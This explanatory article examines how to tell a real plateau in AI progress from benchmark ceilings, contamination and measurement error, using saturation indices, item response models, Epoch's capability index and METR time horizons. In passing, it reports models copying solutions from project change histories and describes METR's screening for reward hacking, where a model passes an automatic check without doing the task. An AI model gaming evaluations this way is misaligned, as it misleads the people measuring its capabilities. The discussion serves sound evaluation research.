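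For GPQA Diamond the evidence of a bend was much stronger (16.7 for the logistic curve against 29.6 for the line), but the asymptote of 92% was still too low. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, which is about 191 of the 198 questions, compared with 182 at 92%. Estimating the ceiling from the share of faulty questions would also have given too low a figure. The tracking site labindex quotes Epoch AI as estimating that about 8% of the questions might be invalid, which implies a ceiling of 92% if no model matches the answer key on them.

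### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and Reuel approached the problem by asking whether a benchmark can still tell the best models apart. For each of 60 text benchmarks, they took the scores of the top five models and compared the gap between first and fifth place with the error they would expect in that gap:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = e^(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, n is the number of questions, and S is the saturation index, which is close to 1 when the gap between the two scores is small compared with the error. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The gap is 0.010, SE is 0.034 and R is 0.30, so S is 0.92. Akhtar and Reuel call saturation high from 0.7 upwards and very high from 0.9. By that standard, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, 14 of them very highly.

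The number of benchmarks counted as saturated depends heavily on one choice in the formula. The usual standard error of a score divides by n, but Akhtar and Reuel divided by √n to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. This treats the 500 questions of MATH-500 as if there were only 22. With all 500, SE falls to 0.007 and S to 0.14, which counts as low saturation. When Akhtar and Reuel divided by n for all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same saturation band out of five, but the order of the benchmarks changed little. Their ranking is therefore more reliable than their finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated.

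Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. About 43% of benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this trend on its own was not statistically significant. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because more questions reduce the expected error in the formula. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Open-ended answers and varied question templates made no clear difference, and multilingual benchmarks appeared less saturated mostly because they were newer. Keeping the questions private did not seem to help either, but this evidence is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

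The most useful part of the study for judging a plateau is its distinction between saturation and stagnation, in which the top models are tied well below the ceiling. Saturation is almost no evidence about whether AI is still improving, but stagnation may be a sign of a real stall, because developers still have points to gain and none of them is gaining any.

The index cannot separate the two, because it measures only how closely the top models are bunched. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark of mixed tasks, had an index of 0.99, higher than MATH-500's, although its top models scored only about 79%. Akhtar and Reuel interpret this as stagnation. Their formula uses the best score so far in place of an independent estimate of the ceiling. Only an audit could establish how much of the remaining 21% was achievable.

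The top companies' models can also be nearly tied while all of them are still improving. On Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, the AI Index reports that the gap between the top four companies shrank from about 97 points to under 25 in a year. Meanwhile, the leading model's score rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026. Even when scores do stagnate, the stagnation can end abruptly. Akhtar and Reuel give the example of the first ARC-AGI puzzles, where a technical breakthrough ended it.

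### Working through a flat benchmark

The first step is to compare the score with the audited ceiling. The record on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's audit in February 2026. OpenAI picked out the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, had at least six engineers review each one, and found 82 faulty. If no legitimate solution could pass those 82, the ceiling was 418 tasks out of 500, or 83.6%. In that case, the rise, which looks like stagnation against a ceiling of 100%, covered more than two thirds of the remaining distance, and the benchmark was close to saturation.

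Such a ceiling is only an estimate. Reviewers who examine only the tasks that models fail will find the faults that lower scores, but will miss lenient tests that accept wrong answers. Vendrow and colleagues note that their method also misses any faulty question on which every model agrees with the answer key.

The next step is to look at the hardest questions separately. Say frontier models have long solved 450 of a benchmark's 500 questions, and the number they solve among the other 50 rises from 10 to 30. The total score rises only from 92% to 96%, but success on the hard questions triples from 20% to 60%. If success on the hard questions stays flat, someone has to check whether those questions are sound.

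Statistics can shorten that search. Truong and colleagues start from the principle that models with high total scores should do better on every sound question than models with low ones. They flag questions where this pattern is weak or reversed, and experts confirmed up to 84% of the flagged questions as faulty. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, give each question a ceiling of its own:

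P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The new terms are c, the chance of matching the answer key by guessing; a, how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones; and d, the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the key. For a sound question, d should be close to 1. Land and Bikel analysed the answers of 114 models to about 19,000 questions and tested whether d = 0 fit the answers to each question better than d = 1. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong labels, judging by a check that used GPT-5.4 to assess the verdicts of several strong models. But d can also be low because a question is too hard for every current model, so a person still has to read the flagged questions. Otherwise, a real limit of AI could be mistaken for a labelling error.

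Some wrong answers on benchmarks with faulty questions are still real model failures. After Vendrow and colleagues cleaned their fifteen benchmarks, most still had no model with a perfect score. When asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time. Those models were available in January 2025, but Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got one GSM8K question wrong. If successive generations of models fail the same valid questions, a ceiling in the test cannot explain those failures.

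A harder test of the same skill can show whether progress has continued after scores on an easier one level off. The record on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months that partly overlapped with the slow stretch on SWE-bench Verified. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, rose by 30 points in a year, according to the AI Index. Both results are evidence against a general stall, but the size of the gains is a poor guide to the pace of progress, because both benchmarks were in the steep part of the S-curve. A harder test can also have faults. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation after its second audit.

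A benchmark's top score can also stop rising because evaluators have stopped running the test. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page shows a top score of 95.45% and a notice that the company no longer tests new models on the benchmark because it is saturated. The top score there will stay the same however good later models are. Epoch AI suggests looking for further room to improve in tasks with images, longer tasks, work that is hard to grade and problems beyond human experts. In one informal test, its staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models at which step of the manual each part was first used. The best model scored about 40%. A low score on such a test may reflect a different skill, so it doesn't show whether models are still improving at the old one. Statistical methods for combining several benchmarks deal with this problem more systematically.

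The last check is for contamination, meaning that a model has seen the test questions or answers during training. Contamination can hide a real stall. If a model has memorised a share m of the answers and solves a share s of the rest, its score is m + (1 − m)s. Suppose that s stays at 60% for four years while m grows from 0 to 10%, 20% and 30%. The score rises from 60% to 64%, 68% and 72%, so the chart shows steady progress even though models got no better at solving questions they hadn't memorised.

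On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that were almost impossible to solve from the instructions. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the instructions did not call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the setting from the software's release notes. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the record had gained in six months. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about each task, and all three reproduced details of the original repairs or task descriptions for some tasks. This proves that the models had been exposed to benchmark material, but not how many points the exposure added. Models can also find answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after some models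 copied solutions from the projects' own change histories.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key are useful for detecting contamination, because a model that has learned the key will repeat them, while a model that works out its own answers should often disagree. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, which scores other models' answers, agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. They could not tell whether it had seen the test data or its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Either would inflate its score, so a later model trained without that advantage could score lower despite being more capable.

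## Measuring progress beyond a benchmark's ceiling

The best models reach the ceiling of most benchmarks in only one to three years, but judging whether progress has slowed takes a longer record. Epoch AI extends the record by combining many benchmarks into one scale, and METR does so by measuring the length of task that models can complete. Both methods can track progress further than a single benchmark can, but they still have a ceiling.

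### Joining benchmarks into one scale

Epoch AI's scale comes from an item response model. Besides ability and difficulty, the usual form has a third term, the discrimination a, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Equivalently, the log-odds of success are a(θ − b). Two benchmarks can share a scale if at least one model has taken both. In this invented example, that model is B:

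| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | not tested |
| B | 88% | 27% |
| C | not tested | 73% |

Suppose the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and both benchmarks have a discrimination of 1. A's 27% on the easy benchmark has log-odds of about −1 and B's 88% has log-odds of about 2, so their abilities are −1 and 2. B's 27% on the hard benchmark has log-odds of about −1, which puts that benchmark's difficulty at 3. C's 73% on the hard benchmark has log-odds of about 1, so C's ability is 4. That is five units above A's, although A and C never took the same test. The formula also predicts that C would score 98% on the easy benchmark and A 2% on the hard one, so neither benchmark could have measured the whole gap by itself.

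The result depends heavily on the discrimination. If it were 0.5 for the hard benchmark, the same scores would put that benchmark's difficulty at 4 and C's ability at 6. The gain from B to C would then be 4 units instead of 2, while the gain from A to B would still be 3. If the models came out a year apart, progress slowed down under the earlier value but sped up under 0.5, and these four scores can't determine which value is right.

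A fourth model that took both tests could help determine the hard benchmark's discrimination. If it scored 95% on the easy benchmark, its estimated ability would be about 3. A score of 50% on the hard one would then imply a discrimination of 1, and 38% would imply 0.5. But 95% is close to the ceiling, where small errors in the score have a large effect on estimated ability. If the model got 96% on the easy benchmark instead, and still got 50% on the hard one, C's estimated ability would rise by almost half a unit. The link between an easy benchmark and a much harder one often has this weakness, because the models that took both tend to score near the top of one or the bottom of the other.

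Ho and colleagues applied the formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. P becomes the model's score, b is the ability at which a model scores 50%, and a is high when a benchmark's questions are about equally hard. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They then used a program to find the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best reproduced all the scores together, with a small penalty on extreme values.

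Benchmark scores alone do not determine the scale's units or zero point. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination leaves each predicted score unchanged, and so does adding the same number to every ability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, the common-sense reasoning test WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 had an estimated ability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. The highest estimated ability to date rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The ability estimates did not use release dates or compute, so the method did not assume this roughly linear trend.

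The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same approach with newer data and different units. Each new fit estimates everything again, so adding a benchmark can change the scores of old models. Anyone checking for a slowdown should take all scores from the same edition of the index.

A single number can also hide differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images and on which Gemini models did better than predicted. If developers moved their effort from coding to a skill that few of the benchmarks test, the index would rise more slowly even if the models were improving as fast as before. The opposite shift would make it rise faster.

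### When hard benchmarks run out

The top of the scale depends on a few difficult benchmarks on which most models score close to zero. Ho and colleagues think their fit somewhat overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are, because most of the available scores lie on the flat lower part of the S-curve.

Scores near zero are also of little use for estimating a benchmark's discrimination. Suppose models with an ability of 2 get 2% on a new benchmark. That score fits a difficulty of 3 and a discrimination of 4, but it fits a difficulty of 5.9 and a discrimination of 1 equally well. A model with an ability of 3 would score 50% in the first case and 5% in the second. If the next model scores 50%, its ability may have risen by an ordinary amount, if discrimination is high, or by an enormous amount, if discrimination is low. Its scores on other benchmarks can distinguish the two cases, but only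 if some of those benchmarks still have room to register the gain.

The opposite problem appears once models have mastered the hardest benchmark. The fitted curve runs up to 100%, although Ho and colleagues acknowledge that faulty questions can keep scores lower. If the true ceiling is 95% and the discrimination is 1, even a perfect model's score corresponds to an ability only 2.9 units above the benchmark's difficulty. ECI has no maximum in principle, but it would flatten as models approached that level unless the data included a harder benchmark. A flat stretch in ECI is therefore good evidence of a plateau only if the leading models still have middling scores on several of its benchmarks.

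### Fitting a time horizon

METR's time horizon uses human working time as its measure of difficulty. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one success in an hour and another in four hours give a task length of two hours. A model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂ t

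Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time in minutes, α is higher for more capable models, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left-hand side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). With β at 0.6, two invented models would have these chances of success:

| Human time | Model with α = 4.2 | Model with α = 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 86% | 92% |
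| 1 hour | 66% | 78% |
| 2 hours 8 minutes | 50% | 65% |
| 4 hours 16 minutes | 35% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 15% | 24% |

The second model's 50% horizon is twice as long as the first's. Every further increase of 0.6 in α doubles the horizon again, so the horizon does not flatten near a maximum as a percentage score does. The horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate. The first model's 80% horizon is 26 minutes, about a fifth of its 50% horizon.

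The curve is a convenient description of the results, but other curves can describe them about as well. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a set of mathematical programming problems and compared it with exponential decay, in which every extra minute of human time cuts the chance of success by the same percentage. The two methods ranked the models in much the same way and gave time horizons of a similar order of magnitude.

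But the choice of curve matters more when the horizon is longer than the longest tasks tested. A model that completes 80% of 8-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of about 25 hours under exponential decay and about 40 hours under the logistic curve above. Only results on longer tasks could show which estimate is closer.

### How the time horizon met its own ceiling

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people 8 hours or less. Version 1.1, which METR released in January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. METR remeasured some of the older models as well as recent ones, and METR published both sets of results:

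| | Version 1 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, timed with people | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The older models' estimated horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, so the doubling time since 2023 became a fifth shorter even though no model had improved. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. The two versions also cover somewhat different sets of models, and the new doubling time lies within the old one's confidence interval. An analyst who combined early points from the first version with later points from the second would overstate the acceleration. A different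 change in tasks could just as easily make progress appear to slow.

The new tasks were enough for only a short time. Cotra counted 19 software tasks in the suite that would take people more than 8 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. On 8 May METR added an early estimate for Claude Mythos Preview and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

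The curve above shows why having so few long tasks is a problem. When the horizon doubles from 16 hours to 32, the chance of success rises from 65% to 77% on an 8-hour task and from 50% to 65% on a 16-hour task. Among 31 long tasks, that is a difference of only four or five successes. A few faulty tasks, or a few inaccurate estimates of how long tasks take people, could hide a doubling or make one appear when there was none. METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of expert work, even if everyone finished.

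METR published its next update, with longer and more open-ended tasks, on 20 November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly but getting harder to measure, and they modelled a combined index alongside the time horizon. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models could finish was still doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

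Whether a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is a change of pace depends on the comparison. METR's original chart showed a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and measured against that record the pace has nearly doubled. Newsroom America wrongly gives the original figure as four months, which would make the pace look almost unchanged. Compared with the 89 days that version 1.1 gave for the period since 2024, the pace has fallen by about a fifth. These comparisons can establish a change of pace only if the old and new figures cover the same kinds of tasks and the periods are clear.

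The figure does count against one forecast of a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about version 1.1, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that the pace would fall in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of developers' compute spending. By late November 2026 the reported pace was still tenfold a year.

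The human times are the other possible source of error. METR treats each one as exact, and when ErnestScribbler allowed for their uncertainty, the confidence intervals around the horizons grew 14% wider. METR also ignores people's failed attempts, and counting those raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Neither change had much effect on the doubling time. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor, and the slope of the trend stays the same.

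An error in the recorded task times that grows with task length would change the slope of METR's chart. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the recorded times for long, hard tasks would be too short compared with those for short, easy ones, and the chart would understate how fast horizons have grown.

### Whether ECI and time horizons confirm each other

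The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that converts their capability score C into a horizon in minutes:

horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

GPT-5's capability score of 2.65 corresponds to a time horizon of about 181 minutes, between METR's two measurements of 138 and 214 minutes. A gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year, doubling it about every four months. The capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

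This agreement would be stronger evidence if the measures were independent, but both lean towards coding and other work that a program can check.

Benchmark designers also choose tasks based on how existing models perform. Suppose a designer lets the best model try each candidate task once and keeps only the tasks it fails. If that model would solve 30% of those tasks on a second attempt, a new model of the same ability would score 30% on the benchmark, while the old one scored 0%. If the designers of both kinds of test chose tasks this way, both measures would show progress that had not happened. Conversely, both could flatten together if designers stopped producing harder tasks.

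METR's method offers some protection because it measures each task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it, not by other models' scores. Ho and colleagues can catch a badly chosen benchmark if it disagrees with the others. But neither safeguard helps if the tasks are unrepresentative.

Evidence from outside both measures is therefore valuable. Cotra points to AI agents that have written a web browser or a C compiler, or converted a large computer game to run on another system. These jobs would take people weeks or months, though the specifications were unusually precise and the results were imperfect.

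A horizon calculated from an ECI score does not count as a second measurement. Naam relies on this kind of conversion to find a large gap between benchmark horizons and horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google. Part of that gap could come from the conversion formula, particularly for models beyond the range where METR had reliable data.

### Whether equal multiples are equal steps

A straight line on METR's chart means the time horizon grows by the same factor each year. It shows steady growth in capability only if every doubling is an equal improvement. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI guarantees this, and that benchmarks therefore can't settle whether AI is improving exponentially or stalling.

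Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this for METR's data. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. The two statisticians, both at Berkeley, replaced that assumption with a flexible curve f, which can rise at different speeds but never falls:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂ t)

A curve relating how long a task takes people to how hard it is for AI was fitted to the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. It was close to a straight line over most of its range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so human time is a poor guide to difficulty for AI in that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

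A second version of their model also let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, let similar tasks be hard or easy together, and treated an AI model's repeated attempts at the same task as partly redundant. If those attempts had been independent, about 60% of model-task pairs would have had all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%, so rerunning a model on the same task added less information than METR's formula assumes.

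To compare the formulas, Nguyen and Fithian fitted each to some families of tasks and used it to predict results on the others. Both of their versions predicted better than the straight-line formula on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. For some of these models, the new horizons fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the most capable models, all the formulas gave nearly the same results.

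A flat stretch in f can make steady progress look like a sudden acceleration. Suppose a model's ability grows by one unit a year. Doubling the task length normally requires one more unit, but going from 2 to 30 minutes requires only half a unit. The horizon then doubles once a year until it reaches 2 minutes, grows fifteenfold in the next six months, and doubles once a year again after that. A steep stretch would create a false slowdown.

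METR's published chart largely avoids this distortion, almost by accident. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities (α) from their second model to METR's units, the results were nearly identical to METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996), and closer to them than their own model's horizons were. The flat stretch barely affects a straight line fitted across the whole range, so METR's figures track ability well even where they are inaccurate as lengths of time. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, and they did not use release dates to estimate the horizons.

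They do warn that the relationship may not hold for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the longest in the current data. Cotra gives a reason to expect another flat stretch there, which is that longer projects can be easier to divide. Debugging a failing test is hard to split among several people, but a team can split up a month-long software project. If an AI agent that can handle 80-hour tasks can also divide a larger project and complete the parts, its horizon could jump from weeks to years with little gain in ability. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

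Nguyen and Fithian propose a check that does not require converting ability into time. They plot the log-odds of success on tasks of fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against the models' release dates. If horizons stop growing while success on 4-hour and 16-hour tasks keeps rising at its earlier pace, the likely cause is a steep stretch in f. If success levels off at every length where models still fail often, and those tasks are sound, the models have stopped improving at this kind of work.

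## How much error a score carries

Every point on a progress chart is an estimate, whether it shows a percentage, an ECI score or a time horizon. An analyst needs to know how far off each point could be before drawing a line through the points.

### Error from the choice of questions

The questions on a benchmark are a small sample of those its designers could have written. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random draw from that larger pool. The standard error is then the typical distance between a model's measured score, s, and its score on the whole pool:

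SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

Here n is the number of questions. For a score of 90% on 200 questions, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 86% to 94%. If a second model with a similar score answers a different 200 questions, the standard error of the difference is √(2.1² + 2.1²), or 3.0 points. The second model would need a lead of about 6 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Halving these standard errors requires four times as many questions.

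Giving both models the same questions reduces the error in the difference between their scores, because an unusually hard set lowers both. Suppose an older model gets 180 of 200 questions right and a newer one gets 186. Only the newer model is right on 12 questions, and only the older one on 6. The other 182 don't help show which model is better, because both models got them right or both got them wrong. The standard error of the 3-point difference is about √18 / 200, or 2.1 points, compared with 2.8 if the models had answered separate sets of 200. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the error in such a paired difference is usually about as large as the error in one model's own score.

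Related questions increase the error in a score. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, about what a test with 1,000 independent questions would have. On RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage, the standard error rose by only a tenth.

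The formula is also unreliable on small tests. It gives a standard error of zero for a model that answers 30 out of 30 questions correctly, although a model with a true score of 91% would do this about 6% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends against such formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. Two AI models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Claims about AI progress usually concern generalized accuracy, which has wider error bars. NIST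 suggests narrowing them with a mixed model, which estimates question difficulty and model ability together, as an item response model does. The intervals are reliable only if the method's assumptions fit the data.

Published error bars are often too narrow. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that the standard errors from typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. A reported standard error of 2.1 points would then actually be 3.5 to 5.3 points.

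### Repeated runs and different set-ups

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a score also depends on the run. Averaging several runs reduces this error but not the error from the choice of questions. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. For two models that score about 50%, the smallest difference that counts as significant is 11 points if their errors are independent. Comparing the models question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

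Scores vary widely between runs on tests where a model works through a task in many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The record on that benchmark had risen by 6 points in the six months before OpenAI's audit, so single runs could have hidden much of the gain or exaggerated it.

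Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, but setting it to zero doesn't remove this variation. Bjarnason and colleagues still found standard deviations above 1.5 points at that setting. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can bias the score.

An average score can be fairly stable even when results on individual tasks are very unstable. *AgentLens* (2026) tested GLM-5.1 five times on the same 32 coding cases. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points out of 100, but on 16 of the cases the model passed in some runs and failed in others.

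The set-up of an evaluation can introduce error that more questions or more runs won't remove. The Decoder reports that Epoch AI compared popular evaluation programs and found that they used different prompts and temperatures. One model's score on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration, a difference of about 12 questions.

The scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work, can matter even more. OpenAI reported 76.3% for GPT-5.1 on SWE-bench Verified, while Epoch AI measured 68% with its own scaffold, according to gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Epoch AI's score for the later GPT-5.2 was 74%. An analyst who compared OpenAI's score for GPT-5.1 with Epoch AI's score for GPT-5.2 would report a fall of about 2 points, although Epoch AI's own scores rose by 6.

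Even the computer that runs the test affects the result. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for models, with six allocations of computing resources. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a gap of 6 points between the most and least generous settings. Under strict limits, a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench later used Anthropic's method to set limits for version 4.0 that should not affect scores. Some attempts still fail because the model exceeds its limit on output tokens, the pieces of text it generates.

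METR checks whether each model had enough tokens and looks for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the automatic check without doing the task properly. People review the suspicious attempts and can change the result. If they found that 4 of the 180 correct answers in the earlier example were hacks, the score would fall by 2 points, about as much as the standard error.

When METR changed its evaluation software, it ran five models on the same tasks with both systems. o3's horizon was 94 minutes on the old system and 78 on the new one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes on the old and 164 on the new (METR, 2026). The improvement from o3 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 30% on the old system and 110% on the new one. Much of that difference may be chance. Task by task, o3 did significantly better on the old system, but on METR's larger set of tasks its horizon was almost the same on both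 (116 and 119 minutes).

### METR's error budget

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates these intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the task families, the tasks within them and the model's attempts, and fitting the curve again each time. The interval contains the middle 95% of the results. One of the method's main authors at METR wrote that they had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

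The top of that interval is 11 times the bottom, or about 3.5 doublings. At the 131-day doubling time METR estimates for the period since 2023, that is about 15 months of progress. With more long tasks in version 1.1 of the suite, the interval narrowed to between 170 and 729 minutes, still about nine months of progress.

In March 2026 METR published a note on how far its assumptions could change the results. It gave these effects on the 50% horizons of recent models:

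| Source of error | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower |
| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |
| Leaving out public tasks | Usually within 5% to 10%, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Correcting a mistake in the fitting | Up to 20% lower |

The confidence intervals already include the choice of tasks, but not the other errors.

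The curve matters because METR's formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, and models occasionally fail them. Fitting those failures flattens the whole curve, which moves its 50% point towards longer tasks. METR tested this by counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the only change was to turn failures into successes.

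Errors in the human times have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of its estimates for tasks without human timings are within a factor of 4. The tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore likely to be ones METR has overestimated. To gauge the effect, METR added more random error to the times, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 7 to 8 hours with most of the curves METR tried. Also restricting the analysis to private tasks reduced the horizon to a little over 5 hours, near the bottom of the confidence interval.

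METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting on 3 March 2026. An unintended regularisation term had penalised steep curves, making every curve slightly too shallow. This tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which made progress look faster than it was.

### Errors that shift a trend and errors that tilt it

An error that all models share can make every time horizon wrong while barely changing the measured pace of progress. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of 29 November 2026, an error in human task times as large as the typical spread between people could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3, but it changed doubling times by less than 10%.

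On METR's logarithmic chart, that factor only adds a constant to each horizon h:

log₂(2.3h) = log₂ h + 1.2

If the chart understated every horizon by this factor, models would have reached each one about five months earlier than it shows, assuming horizons double every 131 days.

A separate reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. It estimated the 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at less than a minute, while METR had reported about 15 minutes. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar method had given 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Although the reanalysis found much shorter horizons than METR did, it estimated a similar doubling time of 4.3 months.

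Faulty tasks are another source of error that models share. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but barely changed their order. Such fixes could still change the apparent rate of progress. If the newest agents gained 12 points and the oldest gained 2, progress would appear much faster even if the order stayed the same.

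An error changes the slope of the trend line when it grows or shrinks from one generation of models to the next, as METR's fitting mistake did. Suppose the true horizon grows sixfold in a year, from 1 hour to 6, and the mistake raises only the second figure, to 7.5 hours. The doubling time would then appear to be 126 days instead of 141. If METR had corrected only the figures for later models, the correction could have looked like a slowdown.

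Errors in the human times for long tasks could also bias the trend. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR relies on an expert's estimate for 29% of its tasks, including most of the longest. If those estimates are twice the true times and the times for short tasks are correct, the horizons of recent models could be overstated by up to a factor of two, while those of older models would hardly be affected. The trend would then include up to one doubling that never happened. Estimates that are too low would hide a real gain, as would using times from more skilled people for the harder tasks. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that such an error could have distorted estimates of how much progress accelerated in 2025.

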